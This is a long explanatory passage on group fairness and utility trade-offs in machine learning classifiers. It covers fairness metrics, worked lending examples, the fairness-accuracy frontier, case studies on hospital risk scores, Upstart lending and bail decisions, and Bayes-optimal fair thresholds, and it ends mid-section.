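# Improving group fairness in machine learning without losing utility

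## What group fairness and utility mean, and how they can conflict

Group fairness in machine learning means that some statistic of a model's decisions or errors is equal across demographic groups. The groups are usually ones that discrimination law protects, such as those defined by race, sex or age. The decisions might determine who gets a loan, who waits for trial in jail, or which tenants get a safety inspection. Utility is whatever measure of usefulness the decision maker wants to preserve, most often accuracy, but sometimes profit or the number of people a programme reaches. Whether more fairness means less utility, as many researchers hold, depends heavily on which statistic is supposed to be equal and how good the model was to begin with.

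### How a model turns data into decisions

A classifier is a rule that assigns a person to a category based on what a decision maker knows about them (the features). For a lender, the features might be income, debts and payment history, and the categories "will repay" and "will default". Most classifiers work in two steps. The model first computes a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance of repayment. The lender then approves everyone who scores above a chosen threshold. Each threshold gives a different classifier, and a lower one approves more people who would repay but also more who would default.

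To build the score, an engineer gathers past cases with recorded outcomes, called labels, and searches for the model with the lowest average loss on them. Loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is; in the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. With $n$ past cases, features $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the engineer looks for the model $h$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

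Training a model to minimise its average loss is called empirical risk minimisation, and doing so without a fairness requirement produces the unconstrained model. The formula doesn't take group membership into account. If nine in ten cases come from one group, that group has nine tenths of the weight in the average, so a model can do badly on everyone else and still have a low average loss.

A model can also fit chance patterns in its training cases, so engineers test it on labelled cases held back from training. Accuracy is the share of these held-out cases in which the prediction matches the label. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, call this "label alignment", a useful phrase because labels can be wrong. Their example is redlining in the United States, where lenders marked qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters.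 A model that reproduced those labels would score as accurate.

### Measures of fairness between groups

Here, $Y=1$ means that a person would repay, $\hat Y=1$ means that the lender approves them, and $G$ is the person's group, A or B.

The oldest measure in this literature is the selection-rate gap,

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)-P(\hat Y=1\mid G=B),$$

which Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, simply call the discrimination of a classifier. When it is zero, the classifier satisfies demographic parity. The true outcome $Y$ does not enter into it, and that causes trouble. A lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass, so long as the percentages matched.

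The gap also shrinks when the lender simply approves fewer people. Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, trained several standard classifiers to predict high income from census records. In the records, 24.7% of people had a high income, and the gap between men and women was 19.9 percentage points. One classifier's predictions had a gap of only 13.5 points, but it put only 15.4% of people in the high-income class. As a share of the largest gap possible at each selection rate, the disparity rose from 54.4% to 59.7%.

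Two other measures do take the outcome into account. The true positive rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender approves; the false positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity, which asks for equal true positive rates,

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\,G=A)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,\,G=B),$$

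and equalized odds, which asks for the same equation with $Y=0$ as well. The thought behind equal opportunity is that people who would pay a loan back should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

The accuracy gap compares how often the predictions are right:

$$\max_{g} P(\hat Y=Y\mid G=g)-\min_{g} P(\hat Y=Y\mid G=g).$$

The accuracy gap counts refusing a good borrower and lending to a bad one as the same mistake. Worst-group performance is the accuracy of the worst-served group, $\min_g P(\hat Y=Y\mid G=g)$. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, use loss instead of accuracy and aim to minimize the highest group loss, $\max_g E[\ell\mid G=g]$. Both versions measure only how well the worst-served group does, so they don't improve when the best-served group is made worse off, even though that narrows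 the accuracy gap.

The selection and error-rate measures assume that a positive decision is worth the same to everyone who receives it, as Wilms and Heitz (2026) point out in *Fairness vs Performance*. But a medical treatment helps a patient who has the disease and may injure one who doesn't. Wilms and Heitz therefore also allow measures that assign a separate benefit or harm to each combination of decision and outcome. Most of the literature uses the simpler selection and error-rate measures.

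### A lender with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. In group A, 300 would repay, and in group B, 200 would. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true outcome is positive, so the base rates are 60% for group A and 40% for group B. The table compares three models the lender might use, with invented figures for the first two.

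| | Ordinary model | Retrained model | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved, A / B | 270 / 140 | 270 / 160 | 300 / 200 |
| Defaulters approved, A / B | 40 / 30 | 40 / 30 | 0 / 0 |
| Selection rate, A / B | 62% / 34% | 62% / 38% | 60% / 40% |
| True positive rate, A / B | 90% / 70% | 90% / 80% | 100% / 100% |
| False positive rate, A / B | 20% / 10% | 20% / 10% | 0% / 0% |
| Accuracy, A / B | 86% / 82% | 86% / 86% | 100% / 100% |
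| Overall accuracy | 84% | 86% | 100% |

The ordinary model's 480 approvals look nearly fair when judged by the accuracy gap (4 points) but very unfair when judged by the gap in selection rates (28 points).

The perfect predictor makes no mistakes, so its true and false positive rates are equal across groups and it satisfies equalized odds. But it approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, so it violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Hardt and his co-authors took this as an argument against demographic parity, since a predictor that matches what happens "can hardly be considered discriminatory". Someone who thinks past injustice produced the 60/40 split need not accept that argument.

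To reach parity, the lender can refuse 100 people in group A who would have repaid, approve 100 people in group B who will default, or do 50 of each. Each option makes 100 mistakes and lowers accuracy to 90%. Kamiran and Calders proved that a perfect classifier cannot be changed to reach parity with fewer mistakes. The mistakes also create gaps between the groups on other measures. If the lender refuses 100 good borrowers in group A, that group's true positive rate drops to 67% while group B's stays at 100%. If the lender instead approves 100 defaulters in group B, the true positive rates stay equal, but the false positive rate is 0% in group A and 33% in group B.

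This is no accident of the numbers. A group's selection rate always equals

$$\text{TPR}\times\text{base rate}+\text{FPR}\times(1-\text{base rate}),$$

where TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. Suppose both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, as equalized odds requires. With base rates of 60% and 40%, their selection rates can then match only if TPR equals FPR, which means that repayers and defaulters have the same chance of approval and the model is useless. A lender who wants a useful model has to choose between the two ideas of fairness, and the choice largely settles how much conflict with accuracy there will be. Equalized odds costs the perfect predictor nothing and demographic parity costs it ten points. Real scores are imperfect, and for them equal error rates can have a price too.

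### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Every possible model can be plotted by its accuracy and its fairness, where fairness means how small some chosen gap is. Kamiran and Calders say that one classifier dominates another if it is at least as accurate and has no more discrimination, and that it strictly dominates if it is also better on at least one of the two. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the models that no other model strictly dominates. It runs from the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate one possible with the available features, to the most accurate model with no gap. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) defines the frontier over all measurable functions of the features, which in effect means every rule anyone could write down, whether or not there is a way to train it.

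A model on the frontier cannot improve on both counts. That is true by definition: if some other model were fairer and just as accurate, the first would not have been on the frontier. A model below the frontier can. The move from the first column of the table to the second is an example. The retrained model finds 20 more good borrowers in group B and approves no additional defaulters, and as a result overall accuracy rises from 84% to 86% while the gaps in selection rate, true positive rate and accuracy all narrow. This is possible only if the ordinary model had left some of the information in the features unused. Being fair does not put a model on the frontier either. A lender who approves nobody satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds at once, with an accuracy of 50%. (The accuracy gap would then be 20 points, because refusing everyone is right more often in group B.)

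Wilms and Heitz showed that, for yes-or-no decisions where the rule may depend on the group, every point on the frontier is a set of thresholds, one per group, applied to the true probability of success. When fairness is measured by the selection-rate gap, this follows from swapping decisions within a group. Suppose a lender approves someone in group B with a 50% chance of repaying and refuses someone in the same group with a 70% chance. Swapping the two decisions keeps the group's selection rate the same and raises the expected number of repaid loans. The lender can repeat such swaps until none remain, which leaves a threshold rule. If fairness instead means equal benefit to the applicants, on some scale of benefits and harms, the best rule can be to approve the people in a group who fall below a threshold, those *least* likely to succeed. To draw the frontier for an artificial population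 of two groups, Wilms and Heitz evaluated four million combinations of thresholds and kept those that no other combination dominated.

The frontier depends on the population, the value of each kind of outcome and the fairness measure, but not on the training method. Altering the data before training, changing the training itself or adjusting the decisions afterwards cannot move a model past the frontier. New features can move the frontier itself, because they change what can be known about the applicants. Where the law forbids the lender to treat groups differently, part of the frontier may be out of reach. However, Wilms and Heitz give an example in which a model without access to group membership still ended up with group-specific thresholds, through other features that correlated with membership.

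Improving fairness does not always require sacrificing accuracy. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the case in which one loss function measures both. If the boundary of what is achievable has no kinks, fairness and accuracy are free of conflict exactly when the two groups have equal errors under every model for which neither group's error can be reduced without increasing the other's. Few real populations are likely to meet this condition.

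Being well below the frontier is probably much more common. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied property tax assessments in the United States, where assessors tend to overvalue cheap houses and undervalue expensive ones, so owners of cheap houses pay too much tax. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used regression-based valuation. Smith and colleagues used 26 million sales to build assessment models, and gave the models more information about each property. Gains in accuracy coincided with gains in fairness more than 99% of the time. Their fairness measure concerns house values, not demographic groups, and adding information moves the frontier as well as the model, so the finding is mainly evidence of how much room for improvement an existing system can have. The study leaves open whether accuracy and fairness would eventually conflict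 in much better models.

### How the dispute arose

The belief in a trade-off is about as old as the field. *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009) posed the problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given attribute, such as sex. Two years later Kamiran and Calders wrote "Clearly there will be a trade-off" and proved that, for classifiers that return only a yes or a no, the best achievable accuracy falls in proportion to the gap removed. They added that with scores, the first reductions in the gap should lose little accuracy, since the decision maker can change the least certain decisions first. Žliobaitė restated the proportional loss in 2015, assuming the labels are correct. In 2017 Berk, Heidari and colleagues, in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, called the loss the "Price of Fairness" and measured it on six datasets. Cooper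 and Abrams found that much of this literature relied on experiments and that researchers generally accepted the trade-off as fact, whatever measures they used. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) still describes the trade-off as generally accepted to be ubiquitous, but lists exceptions.

There are now three competing positions, which partly answer different questions. One is that fairness inherently reduces utility. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) considered judges who decide whom to detain before trial. They proved that the rule with the highest utility, weighing crimes prevented against the costs of detention, applies one risk threshold to every defendant. Equalizing detention rates or false positive rates across races generally requires a different threshold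 for each race, which lowers utility. The loss was sizeable in their data from Broward County, Florida. The logic is hard to fault, since the best option in a restricted set cannot beat the best option overall. But it applies to optimal rules, and a model in use may fall some way short of optimal.

Others argue that improving fairness causes a negligible loss of utility in practice. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examined four programmes with limited places, including mental health outreach in Kansas and housing inspections in San José. Unadjusted models had true positive rates that favoured one group by 50% to 250%. Setting a separate threshold for each group removed most of this disparity and changed precision, the share of selected cases that were truly in need, by at most one percentage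 point in any programme. These results concern equal true positive rates under a fixed budget and do not show how much demographic parity would have reduced utility.

The third view is that the trade-off is an artefact of how researchers measure accuracy. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan simulated data in which they knew both the true labels and a biased version of them. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against the biased labels but more accurate when scored against the true ones. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) defined fairness as equal opportunity and proved that any fair classifier that looks suboptimal on biased data is both fair and optimal on some ideal data distribution. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, likewise argue for measuring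 fairness and accuracy on data that represent a "fair world". It is hard to tell when this view applies to a real dataset. A proof that an ideal distribution exists does not show that it describes the actual population, and Wick, Panda and Tristan assumed in their simulation that true labels do not depend on group. They write that enforcing fairness could hurt accuracy where groups do differ in the outcome.

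## Choosing the utility that must not fall and the baseline to compare with

A claim that a model became fairer "without harm" is incomplete unless it specifies how utility is measured, whose utility counts, how small a loss must be to be ignored, and which model or person the new model is compared with. Changing any one of these can reverse the conclusion.

### Which measure of utility

In the earlier example of the lender with 1,000 applicants, the ordinary model approved 410 people who would repay and 70 who would default. Suppose the lender lowers the score that applicants from group B need, and so approves 20 more repayers and 20 more defaulters from that group. Suppose also that a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $500.

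| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, A / B | 62% / 34% | 62% / 42% |
| True positive rate, A / B | 90% / 70% | 90% / 80% |
| False positive rate, A / B | 20% / 10% | 20% / 17% |
| Accuracy, A / B | 86% / 82% | 86% / 82% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 85% | 83% |
| Profit | $6,000 | −$2,000 |

The change leaves accuracy the same, both overall and within each group, because the 20 new good loans offset the 20 new bad ones. It also narrows the gaps in selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate. But it turns the lender's profit into a loss. At these prices, the lender gains from a loan only if the applicant's chance of repaying, $p$, satisfies $100p > 500(1-p)$, that is, if $p$ is above 83%.

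Measuring the value of decisions this way comes closest to what a decision maker cares about, but someone has to put a number on each outcome. A lender can get these numbers from its accounts, but a court has no similar records for the harm of a needless month in jail.

Other measures avoid the pricing but have their own limitations. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person with a negative one. It is useful when one outcome is rare. In HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images that Tan and colleagues use, 86% of the images show benign lesions, so a classifier that labels every lesion benign is 86% accurate but medically useless. Its AUC is 50%, the same as random guessing. But AUC depends only on the scores, not on the cut-off, so it would have stayed the same when the lender changed the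 cut-off for group B.

Precision among the top $k$ suits a programme with $k$ places because it measures how many of the people selected have the need the programme serves, but it ignores everyone ranked lower. Mean loss uses every person's exact score, so it is sensitive to small improvements. However, an engineer can lower it by making the model more confident about easy cases without changing any decisions.

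### The hospital algorithm that predicted cost

A measure can also mislead because the recorded outcome is the wrong one. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had its inputs, scores and objective, which outsiders rarely get, and health records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

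The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly similar costs. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients were less healthy, with 4.8 active chronic conditions on average compared with 3.8 for White patients.

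The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues turned to other possible explanations from earlier research: transport, the demands of jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' own biases. Because of the difference in spending, a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to incur the same costs and receive the same score, and predicting cost more accurately would have preserved this gap.

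The researchers simulated a correction to see how the gap affected enrolment. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models, all without race, that differed only in the label. The table gives results for patients held back from training. The first three rows show the share of each outcome that came from the 3% of patients with the highest scores, so higher is better. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

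| | Trained on total cost | Trained on avoidable cost | Trained on chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs captured | 16.5% | 14.2% | 12.1% |
| Avoidable costs captured | 18.7% | 21.5% | 18.2% |
| Chronic conditions captured | 10.5% | 13.0% | 14.8% |
| Black share of the top 3% | 14.1% | 21.0% | 26.7% |

Moving from the first model to the third nearly doubles the Black share of the top group. If a hospital measures utility by total costs, the move would lower it by more than a quarter. Utility would rise by about two fifths if the hospital measures it by illness, and would hardly change if it uses avoidable costs.

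Predicting total cost was understandable, since saving money is part of a programme's purpose and the wider industry used the same label. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, and that they increase spending on primary care and home health. This is a reason to predict avoidable costs or illness instead. Using either label still assumes that the people with the greatest needs benefit most, because neither measures how much a patient would gain from the programme.

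The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same pattern. At a given risk score, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The company and the researchers then tried changing only the label, to one that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, without any fairness constraint in training.

### Whose utility counts

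Because larger groups weigh more in overall accuracy, a one-point gain for a group that makes up 90% of the population cancels a nine-point loss for everyone else. The per-group no-harm condition forbids such an exchange. With $h_0$ as the baseline and $h$ as the new model, it requires

$$E[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid G=g]\;\le\;E[\ell(h_0(X),Y)\mid G=g]\quad\text{for every group } g.$$

Tan and colleagues judge fairness methods by this inequality. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) uses it as a training constraint in a system that gives each group its own classifier. The condition rules out levelling down because no group's utility may fall.

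Average accuracy can hide a loss for the worst-served group, as it does in one of Tan and colleagues' benchmark results. They tested a data-based method called FIS on Facet, a set of 30,000 photographs in which the task is to say whether a face is visible. FIS brought the sexes closer to demographic parity and equalized odds, and overall accuracy was almost unchanged, at 67.60% against 67.55% for the unconstrained model. But accuracy for the worst-served group fell slightly, from 64.25% to 63.53%.

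*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly stricter requirement, that every group does strictly better. One reason is that people can reasonably disagree about how to weight the groups. If one group is wealthier, its loans may be worth more and mistakes about its members may cost more. A model that is better for each group is better under any positive weights, so nobody has to agree on the weights. The drawback is that a strict per-group rule rejects a change that raises one group's accuracy by ten points and lowers another's by a tenth of a point, which many people would accept.

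Accuracy within a group also does not fully reflect what its members want. Suppose the lender becomes stricter with group A and turns away all 40 defaulters it used to approve, along with 30 more people who would have repaid. Mistakes in group A fall from 70 to 60 and accuracy rises from 86% to 88%, so the condition holds even though 30 creditworthy people have lost their loans.

*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) applies the idea to individual cases. It trains several specialised classifiers and assigns each person to one of them. A case counts as free of harm if the assigned classifier does at least as well on it as a classifier trained on everyone (which the paper calls rationality) and at least as well as each of the other specialised classifiers (envy-freeness). The paper reports the share of cases that meet both conditions. Because each prediction is scored as right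 or wrong, a case that every classifier gets wrong also passes. The measure therefore shows how often people received the best available prediction, even if that prediction was wrong.

A business may care only that its profit doesn't fall. Auerbach and colleagues' definition of utility allows for this, since it covers the average profit from each group's customers as well as rates of correct classification. But protecting only total profit doesn't protect applicants. For example, the lender in the first table could recover its $8,000 by refusing more people from group A.

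### How much loss to tolerate

Auerbach and colleagues build the tolerance into their definition of an improvement. Write $U_g$ for the utility of group $g$ and $D$ for the size of the disparity. The new model has to satisfy

$$\frac{U_g^{\text{new}}}{U_g^{\text{old}}}>1+\Delta_g \ \text{ for each group,}\qquad \frac{D^{\text{new}}}{D^{\text{old}}}<1-\Delta_f.$$

Setting $\Delta_g=-0.01$ allows any loss below 1% in a group's utility, and setting $\Delta_f=0.2$ requires the disparity to shrink by more than a fifth. An analyst can vary these numbers and report which combinations the data support, which is more informative than a single yes or no.

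How strict a percentage limit is depends on what it is a percentage of. If a model is 99% accurate, losing 1% of that accuracy takes it to about 98% and nearly doubles its mistakes. When mistakes are rare and serious, it makes more sense to set the limit on the error rate.

A tolerance of zero for lost utility favours whatever model is already in place. The tolerance became the main point of contention in a review of Upstart, an American company that uses AI in lending. The law firm Relman Colfax monitored the company's fair-lending work from 2020 to 2024 at the request of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), the monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants, but no disparities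 in pricing and no evidence that the model's variables were close proxies for protected groups. The monitor proposed an alternative model with a smaller disparity. Upstart accepted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations but rejected this one, saying the change would make the model less accurate.

The two sides never agreed on what counted as comparable performance. Relman Colfax argued that the comparison should account for uncertainty about how well any model will perform on future borrowers. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* quotes the final report's objection to a test that an alternative fails unless its performance is "exactly equal to a baseline model".

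The monitor had a point about measurement. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of 84%, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, so a measured gap of a tenth of a point is weak evidence of a real difference. Testing both models on the same people makes the comparison more precise but doesn't remove the uncertainty. Still, uncertainty is a poor reason to allow a large tolerance, because a developer who tests on few cases has wide error bars and could use them to pass off a real loss as noise.

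A statistician can calculate a tolerance for measurement error, but how much real accuracy or profit to give up for a smaller disparity is a value judgment. Whoever is accountable for the decisions, such as a hospital's management or a regulator, should make that judgment after hearing from the people affected. The model's developer has an interest in the answer and should not set it alone. It is best to fix the tolerance before anyone sees the results, because the choice can change whether a model passes. For example, the four public programmes in which separate thresholds changed precision by at most one percentage point would all pass with a tolerance of one point, but some might fail with a tolerance of zero.

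Small tolerated losses can add up. If each of ten successive updates loses 1% of the previous model's utility, the last model has lost almost 10% of the original utility. An organisation that updates its model often should keep comparing it with a fixed baseline.

### Which baseline to compare with

Almost any method looks harmless when compared with a bad model. Suppose a fairness method gives the lender an accuracy of 86% in group A and 84% in group B. Compared with the ordinary model, which had 86% and 82%, neither group loses accuracy. But compared with the retrained model, which had 86% in both groups, group B loses two percentage points and an accuracy gap opens between the groups.

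For this reason, Tan and colleagues tuned their unconstrained models carefully before comparing fairness methods with them. They trained many versions with different settings and recorded the best accuracy any version reached for each group. They treated these accuracies as an ideal point, which a single model might not reach, and chose the version closest to it as the baseline. They then looked for versions of each fairness method that beat the baseline in both groups. If there were none, they looked for versions that helped the worse-served group at the other's expense. Most of the fairness methods did not significantly outperform the tuned baseline when utility was taken into account. The settings with the clearest effect on fairness were ordinary engineering choices: the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training), its learning rate, and the pretrained model from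 which training starts.

This baseline is demanding, and in one respect it is already a fairness intervention, because picking the version closest to the best result in each group favours models that perform well for both groups. A team that picks its baseline by overall accuracy alone may start from a less fair model, and would then credit its fairness method with gains that better model selection could have produced.

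For an organisation deciding whether to replace its system, the natural baseline is the system in use. Auerbach and colleagues take this approach, and their later test on the Obermeyer data found that large gains in fairness were possible without a loss of accuracy. Beating the system in use shows only that it was below the fairness-accuracy frontier. Fairness and accuracy may still conflict on the frontier itself. The system in use can also change during the comparison. Upstart updated its model before its monitor, Relman Colfax, had finished analysing an alternative, so the monitor recommended that the company apply its methods to current and future models instead of adopting that alternative.

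Where no algorithm is in use yet, the baseline is human judgment. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studies American bail hearings, in which a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at liberty. The judge is supposed to base this decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, which an algorithm can learn to make from past cases. The paper compares the judges' decisions with simulated ones based on the algorithm's predictions. A fair comparison has to hold either the jailing rate or the crime rate fixed, since jailing more people can reduce crime even without better predictions.

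Only released defendants have a chance to offend, so nobody knows what the jailed ones would have done. The outcomes of released defendants with similar files are not a reliable substitute, because a judge may have jailed someone for courtroom behaviour that no file records. That defendant would then be more dangerous than the file indicates.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this in several ways, one of which relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their later conduct is on record. An analyst can start with the people the lenient judge released, let the algorithm pick which of them to jail until the jailing rate matches the strict judge's, and then compare the crime rates. This works only for defendants whom at least some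 judges release, because the outcomes of those whom every judge would jail remain unknown.

In one of the study's simulations, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the authors found that such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. These figures are simulated, and judges may have aims beyond the outcome that the algorithm predicts. The gains are compatible with the proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that fairness constraints on detention generally lower utility. That proof uses the best possible rule as its baseline, and the judges' decisions were evidently far from it.

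The hospital data allow both comparisons for a single candidate model. The patients actually enrolled in the care programme, largely through their doctors' decisions, were 19.2% Black and accounted for 2.9% of all costs and 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated filling the same number of places with the patients their model predicted to be sickest. That group was 29.2% Black and accounted for 6.7% of costs and 7.6% of conditions, so the model beat actual enrolment on both measures of utility while selecting more Black patients. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors, because eligibility rules and other factors missing from the data also shaped real enrolment. Filling the places by predicted cost instead would have selected a group that was 17.2% Black and accounted for 10.0% of costs. The health-based model would have captured a third less in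 costs than this baseline.

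## Calculating the loss that no method can avoid

A fairness requirement can lower accuracy even when a lender makes the best possible use of its data. This unavoidable loss is the difference in accuracy between the most accurate rule that the features allow and the most accurate rule that also meets the requirement. Both rules are ideals that models in use usually fall short of.

### The best rule without a fairness requirement

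Let $p$ be an applicant's chance of repaying, given every feature the lender can see. The lender makes a mistake with probability $1-p$ if it approves the applicant and $p$ if it refuses. It is right most often if it approves everyone whose $p$ is above one half. This rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier, and its error rate is the average, over all applicants, of the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$.

When some mistakes are worse than others, the threshold changes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculated it for bail decisions, expressing the harm of jailing one defendant, $c$, in violent crimes. Jailing a defendant whose risk of committing a violent crime is $p$ prevents $p$ violent crimes on average and does harm equal to $c$, so the best rule jails everyone whose risk is above $c$. Race doesn't affect this rule, because jailing two people with the same risk prevents the same expected number of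 crimes in each case.

A single threshold gives people with equal risk the same decision, but it usually produces different selection rates and error rates across groups. This can happen even if the groups have the same base rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two populations with the same average risk, one of which had more people at very high risk. Under a single threshold, more of that population went to jail, including more people who would have done no harm.

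### Why fairness requirements lead to separate thresholds

The earlier argument about swapping loan decisions within a group also applies to a court that must jail the same share of each group, so the court should jail the riskiest people in each. If that share is 30% and one group has more high-risk members, the cutoff for the riskiest 30% is higher in that group, so the court needs a different risk threshold for each group.

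The argument for equal false positive rates has one more step. In bail, a false positive is a jailed defendant who would not have committed a violent crime. Suppose a court jails ten people from one group with a 10% risk each, and releases eighteen people from the same group with a 50% risk each. If the court swaps them, it frees nine harmless people and jails nine other harmless people, so the group's false positive rate stays the same. But with eight more people in jail, it now prevents nine crimes instead of one, which is a gain as long as jailing one person does less harm than one violent crime. Such swaps remain possible until the court jails everyone in the group above some level of risk and nobody below it.

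Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best rules have this form but gave no formula for the thresholds. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, derived one. Suppose the aim is accuracy, the requirement is a limit on the selection-rate gap, and group A has the higher selection rate. If the groups make up shares $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ of the population, the best thresholds are

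$$\frac12+\frac{t}{2\pi_A}\ \text{ for group A},\qquad \frac12-\frac{t}{2\pi_B}\ \text{ for group B},$$

where $t$ is just large enough to bring the gap within the limit. The smaller group's threshold moves further. To change the selection rate of a group by one percentage point, a lender has to change the decisions of 1% of its members, which is a small number of people if the group is small. If the groups make up 90% and 10% of applicants, the smaller group's threshold moves nine times as far.

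Equal opportunity calls for a different adjustment. A decision affects the true positive rate only if the applicant would in fact repay, so approving someone with a high chance of repaying does more for the group's rate than approving someone with a low chance. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give the resulting thresholds. If group A has the higher true positive rate, they are

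$$\frac{1}{2-t/r_A}\ \text{ for group A},\qquad \frac{1}{2+t/r_B}\ \text{ for group B},$$

where $r_A$ is the share of all applicants who belong to group A and would repay, and $r_B$ is the same for group B.

These formulas require the lender to know each applicant's group. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, found the best rule for a lender that doesn't. Let $q$ be the chance that an applicant belongs to group A, judging by the other features. For the selection-rate gap, the lender should approve the applicant if

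$$p>c+\lambda\,(q-\pi_A),$$

where $c$ is the ordinary threshold and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the lender corrects the gap. The more an applicant resembles group A, the higher the threshold. A member of group B who happens to resemble group A therefore faces a higher threshold as well. Because the correction reaches some of the wrong people, it can cost more accuracy than a correction by actual group. It can never cost less, since a lender that knows the groups could always choose to ignore them. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends this kind of person-by-person correction to cases with several protected attributes, such as race and sex together.

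### The cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the loss for 3,377 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a model to predict whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. Its inputs were age, sex, number of prior convictions and score from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. They then looked for the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime while jailing 30% of defendants.

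With a single threshold, the court would jail 40% of Black defendants and 18% of White defendants. Among those who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it would jail 32% of Black defendants and 14% of White defendants. The table shows the effects of three fairness requirements. The first column of figures is the increase in violent crime by released defendants, compared with the single threshold. "Low-risk" means the court would have released the person under the single threshold.

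| Requirement | Increase in violent crime | Low-risk share of those jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal jailing rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal jailing rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The number of people in jail stays the same, so for each low-risk defendant the court jails, it releases a higher-risk one.

These figures depend on the data. The model had few features, and the loss could be larger or smaller with better information. The model also predicts arrest, which is an imperfect record of crime. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black offender than a White one, the model overestimates the risk of Black defendants relative to White ones, and the calculation overstates what the court loses by jailing fewer Black defendants. The paper calls its measure "immediate utility" because it leaves out long-term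 effects on communities.

The estimates are also for removing each disparity completely. A court that only wanted to reduce the 22-point gap in jailing rates would face a smaller loss, and probably a much smaller one.

### Why the first gains are cheap

Suppose a lender's applicants fall into two groups of equal size, and their chances of repaying have a density of 1 in each group near the threshold of 0.5. This means that 1% of each group has a chance between 0.50 and 0.51, another 1% between 0.51 and 0.52, and so on. Group A has the higher selection rate. If the lender raises group A's threshold by $t$ and lowers group B's by $t$, it refuses a share $t$ of group A that it used to approve and approves a share $t$ of group B that it used to refuse. The selection-rate gap shrinks by $2t$.

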